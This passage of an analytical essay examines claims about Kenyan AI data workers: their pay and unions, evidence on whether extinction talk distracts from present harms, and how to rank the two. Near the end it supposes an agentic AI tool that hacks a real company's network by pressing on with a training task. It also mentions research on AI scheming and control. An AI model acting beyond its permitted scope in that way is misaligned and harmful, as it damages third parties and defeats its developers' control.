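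Sama's work for Meta suggests that *s*, the share of a development budget that goes to low-paid annotators, is far below 5%. Most of the 1,108 people who received redundancy notices in 2026 had worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. At the trial's $301 a month, employing all 1,108 would cost about $4 million a year, and tripling their pay would add $8 million. If the development budget were $14.3 billion, the size of Meta's investment in Scale AI, *s* would be about 0.03%, and tripling pay would add 0.06% to the budget.

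For some expert work the share is much larger. The blogger ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that 600 high-quality annotations cost about $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing for the training that used them. Counting only data and computing, *s* is above 99%, and doubling the pay would nearly double the total cost. But annotations that cost $100 each probably don't come from the workers the essay is about. Raising pay would affect costs most where pay is already high.

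A raise would hit outsourcing firms harder than their clients, because wages are a large part of what such firms spend. Muldoon and colleagues point out that clients can move a contract to the other side of the world over a small difference in price. A raise in Nairobi alone might therefore send the work elsewhere without slowing AI, which is a reason for workers to organise across borders, as claim 5 recommends.

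### Workers' power to refuse

The essay's second reason is that workers with more bargaining power would slow companies down. Workers who could refuse a project, or refuse to start until someone had studied its dangers, might delay it even if their wages were a tiny part of its cost. This would only work if the client couldn't replace them quickly and they were willing to refuse over harm to other people as well as over pay. Such workers could also delay useful work. If Sama's workers had refused to label abusive text for OpenAI, ChatGPT's safety filter might have arrived later.

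So far the clients have had more power. Meta ended its smart-glasses contract with Sama less than two months after Swedish newspapers published workers' complaints about footage they had seen, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The timing does not prove retaliation, but other workers may well take it as a warning.

The African Content Moderators Union grew out of the disputes at Sama and was founded in 2023. Mathenge, a co-founder, lists demands including living wages, transparent pay and common industry standards, but reports no agreement with an employer. The moderators have won their clearest victories in court.

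Kanyugi and nine colleagues formed a collective in late 2023 and hoped to make it a trade union. That proved difficult in Kenya, so in early 2025 they founded the Data Labelers Association for the country's annotators instead. It wants collective bargaining agreements with the companies that employ its members, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. It had 1,100 members by June 2026, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), though Kanyugi says most keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms.

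Its most concrete result so far is at the outsourcing company CloudFactory, which now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects. WageIndicator credits the association's publicity for this, though CloudFactory may have had other reasons. Pay remains a problem. WageIndicator and the association surveyed 57 data workers and found that most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only about two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover both living costs and the expenses of self-employment. The survey was small and voluntary, and it took place during the layoffs at Sama. During the 2026 International Labour Conference, both Kenyan organisations were still calling on the government to protect workers, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026).

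Some workers now organise across borders, a hope expressed in the essay. Data workers from Kenya and Germany have drawn up joint demands, which appear in SUPERRR Lab's *Data workers demand safe and fair conditions*. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups gave Teleperformance formal notice over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary. If mediation does not begin within three months, they can sue in France. RFI describes this as the first such challenge in Europe to a data company over its subsidiary. The challenge may give workers leverage that a strike in Nairobi would not, because Teleperformance can move its moderation work to another country far more easily than it can move its headquarters out of France.

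## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Claim 3 is that talk of superintelligent machines distracts the public from the workers behind AI. "Distract" could mean three things. Talk of extinction might make people worry less about present harms. It might draw research, grants and legislation away from those harms, whatever the public feels. Or it might give companies a more convenient topic than pay and contracts.

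### The argument in premises

Critics have mostly made the distraction argument in interviews and opinion pieces, without setting out its steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as an argument with two premises. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper comes partly from the side being criticized.

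The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, and helps companies turn public discussion toward future risks, which leads political leaders to aim legislation at AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. Anyone who rejects the conclusion that it distracts from those harms has to reject at least one premise.

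Swoboda and colleagues find both premises weak. For each claimed effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives influenced policy long before anyone discussed extinction, and in industries such as tobacco they used that influence to play down risks. On the second premise, they argue that attention is not always fixed, because worry about one danger of a technology can spread to its other dangers.

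They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported" but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer worried about present harms might work on removing bias from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

The paper makes a stronger case that critics have not proved their claim than that the claim is false. For example, its evidence on how companies frame the debate is a few anecdotes, including one about Google's chief executive calling biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable".

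### What extinction headlines do to public concern

The evidence on public opinion is much better. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first and third used American participants, and the second was split evenly between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

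The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
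| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it occurred (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Only one result favours the distraction claim, a drop of 0.42 points in May that narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, and the simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. In June, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

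This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not, at least in the short run, make people care less about the harms they already know of. It is weaker evidence about data workers, because the immediate harms in the article include bias, misinformation and job losses, but not the pay or treatment of people who label data. A headline also can't reduce a concern that people never had, and the essay's complaint is that the public barely knows these workers exist.

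The experiments also don't test how editors choose stories. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines, whereas the essay criticises news outlets for choosing a story about a sentient chatbot over stories about labour. Counting labour stories before and after a burst of extinction coverage would test this more directly.

Talk of extinction may not draw much of the public's attention. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that, in a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them, while jobs and children were the strongest.

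At least one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has changed his mind. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes a post in which he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had dropped the argument over a year before the experiments came out. He also doubted that it held for policy, because campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

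### Research, grants and laws

Resources could move even if public opinion did not. In an early analysis from 2023, cited by Swoboda and colleagues, Grunewald found that Google searches for most of the AI ethics advocates and organisations examined were at least as common after the burst of extinction coverage that spring as before it. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the safety community than to the ethics community.

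Grunewald also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics, none of which was data work. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, but a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright. The fall for "AI ethics" was smaller, at 0.1. Both topics still drew more searches after the burst than before it. The method assumes that nothing except general interest in AI influenced both searches for existential risk and searches for the other topics.

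Grant funding also continued. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, the institute behind the 2022 essay, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, a rise from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation had also given DAIR $1 million over two years in 2021, but Grunewald's list includes no renewal, so DAIR's total income may not have risen. August 2023 was also too early to see much effect from a debate that had become prominent that spring, since foundations often plan grants months ahead.

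In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. Silva and Oduro write that safety is "overshadowing" ethics.

But ethics research also grew, from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety's gain in share therefore came from other AI research. Ethics did fall to 4.2% of papers at the machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where nearly all safety work appears, and this is the best sign of crowding out. Even so, those conferences published 836 ethics papers in 2025, more than all ten conferences did in 2020. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, but paper counts cannot show whether it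 would have.

Most of the new safety papers were not about extinction. About 72% were on interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or alignment training (teaching models to behave as intended). Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers mainly concerned controlling AI systems that might resist, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

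Silva and Oduro also found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. This gap is partly due to their definitions, since they defined ethics research as research on such harms and did not count catastrophic risk by itself as a harm to people.

Even within ethics, few papers focus on data workers. Labour and data work was the main subject of 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1.4%, while fairness and discrimination accounted for 1,778. The 2022 essay complained that researchers in ethical AI had mostly worked on bias, transparency and fairness. The methods ethics researchers use are a more likely explanation for this than competition from safety, which was still only 1.5% of papers in 2023, the year after the essay appeared. More than two thirds of ethics papers rely on automated measurements and about a tenth study people, and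 datasets do not usually include what their labellers earned.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. They describe the distraction argument as one source of the split but do not test it. The separation makes it less likely that established ethics researchers are leaving for safety, though students and funders may still be choosing between the fields. The divide is less complete than the 83% suggests, since 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. Open hostility is rare in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classed only 32 of 3,555 papers as confrontational, and 95% as not engaging with the tensions.

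Some shift in attention is easiest to see in law. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example is now out of date, because in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which Silva and Oduro cite as part of a turn toward catastrophic risk. The UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 also leaned toward such risks, as three of its four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. Still, legislators can pass more than one kind of law. To show displacement, critics would need to find a labour or discrimination bill that failed because legislators were focused on catastrophic risk.

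### A convenient subject for companies

The third meaning of "distract" is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls existential risk an "ideological distraction" from the concentration of economic and computing power. He argues that it lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. He lists this among the "direct, observable consequences" of the debate, but gives no example of a firm that escaped a rule this way.

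Some AI companies have a motive to talk about extinction rather than present harms, because a company that warns of a future danger may look responsible without changing how it uses contractors. Heads of AI companies signed the 2023 statement calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority.

Meta, the company most involved in the Kenyan lawsuits, doesn't fit well with the theory that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, made a version of the same argument when he said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions. In Kenya, outsourcing has shielded the company far more than talk of extinction has.

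### Which problem should come first

Even if talk of extinction takes some attention from data workers, that is a mistake only if the workers need the attention more. Showing that their hardship is real does not establish this, because the comparison depends on what additional effort would achieve on each problem.

An extra million dollars spent on existential risk would do more good on average than the same money spent on helping data workers if *d* × *L* exceeds *B*, where *d* is the reduction in the probability of extinction, *L* is the loss extinction would cause, and *B* is the benefit to the workers. *L* is so large that, counting only the eight billion or so people now alive, lowering the probability by one in a billion would save eight lives on average. As an example of *B*, at the wages in the Nairobi trial, a million dollars would raise the pay of 1,108 annotators, as many as Sama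 laid off in 2026, by about a quarter for one year.

But nobody has measured *d*. It could even be negative if, as Gebru and Torres argue, the movements that warn about extinction also drive the race to build human-level AI.

Silva and Oduro quote two well-known arguments for putting extinction first. When asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues will not matter once everyone is dead, and that extinction is not a distant prospect. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked about risks that Gebru and her co-authors had raised, replied that the possibility of much smarter machines replacing humans was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Both arguments are mainly about the size of *L* and do not address how much another million dollars would reduce the danger.

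Experts do not agree on a ranking either. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, though Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes another survey, in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about existential risk. The results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something else.

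*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their top three concerns for 2025–2030 from 24 kinds of risk. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them, only about twice the share expected from random picking. These rankings reflect how worried experts are about each risk, and they provide little evidence about where more effort would help most.

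Critics also dispute who gets to rank harms. Silva and Oduro argue that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it, and that anti-Black racism has been catastrophic for the people subjected to it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* similarly objects that wealthy countries' fear of extinction overlooks harms that people in the global South already suffer, though it accepts that existential risks should not be dismissed entirely. These are strong objections to treating a harm as minor because it falls on a particular group, but they are less effective against Tegmark's point, because extinction would kill the members of that group too.

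El Louadi objects to *d*. He rates misaligned superintelligence as almost impossible to work on now, because nobody can design rules for a system that doesn't exist. If he is right, even a huge *L* might not justify much spending. But many proposed safety measures can be tested on existing models. He also rates the concentration of power, one of his own priorities, as hard to address.

Some researchers reject the choice between present and future harms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing AI could add to existential risk from other sources, without any superintelligence. On that view, work on some present harms also reduces the risk of catastrophe. This only slightly strengthens the case for helping data workers, since a labeller's low pay seems unlikely to contribute much to extinction.

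### Are machines with their own agency "far from reality"?

The other half of claim 3 is that superintelligent machines "with their own agency and decision-making power" are far from reality. This was easier to defend in 2022, when the AI in the news was a chatbot that answered questions. Developers now give models long tasks and let them act on other computers.

El Louadi still defends the essay's view of superintelligence. He argues that no AI system has kept improving itself without human help, and that human researchers came up with every major new design of 2023–2025. His evidence stops in November 2025, so it doesn't cover newer systems. It is also more relevant to superintelligence than to agency, since a machine can act on its own without being able to redesign itself.

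More recent sceptics concede more about agency. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can act with some autonomy while people set its goals and the conditions of its use. They accept that this autonomy is real but warn against inferring human-like intentions or moral responsibility from it. Their term allows companies to be held responsible for what their systems do, which was the essay's aim.

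But the usual arguments for existential risk require a system that pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend and cannot reliably stop. The system need not be sentient or have human-like intentions. If a developer told an agentic AI tool to attack a practice network but mistakenly left it connected to the internet, the tool might break into a real company's computers simply by carrying on with its task, without wishing anyone harm. That would not mean that superintelligence is close or that people would be unable to stop such a system. But AI systems can already act with some autonomy, so "far from reality" is a poor reason for dismissing existential risk.
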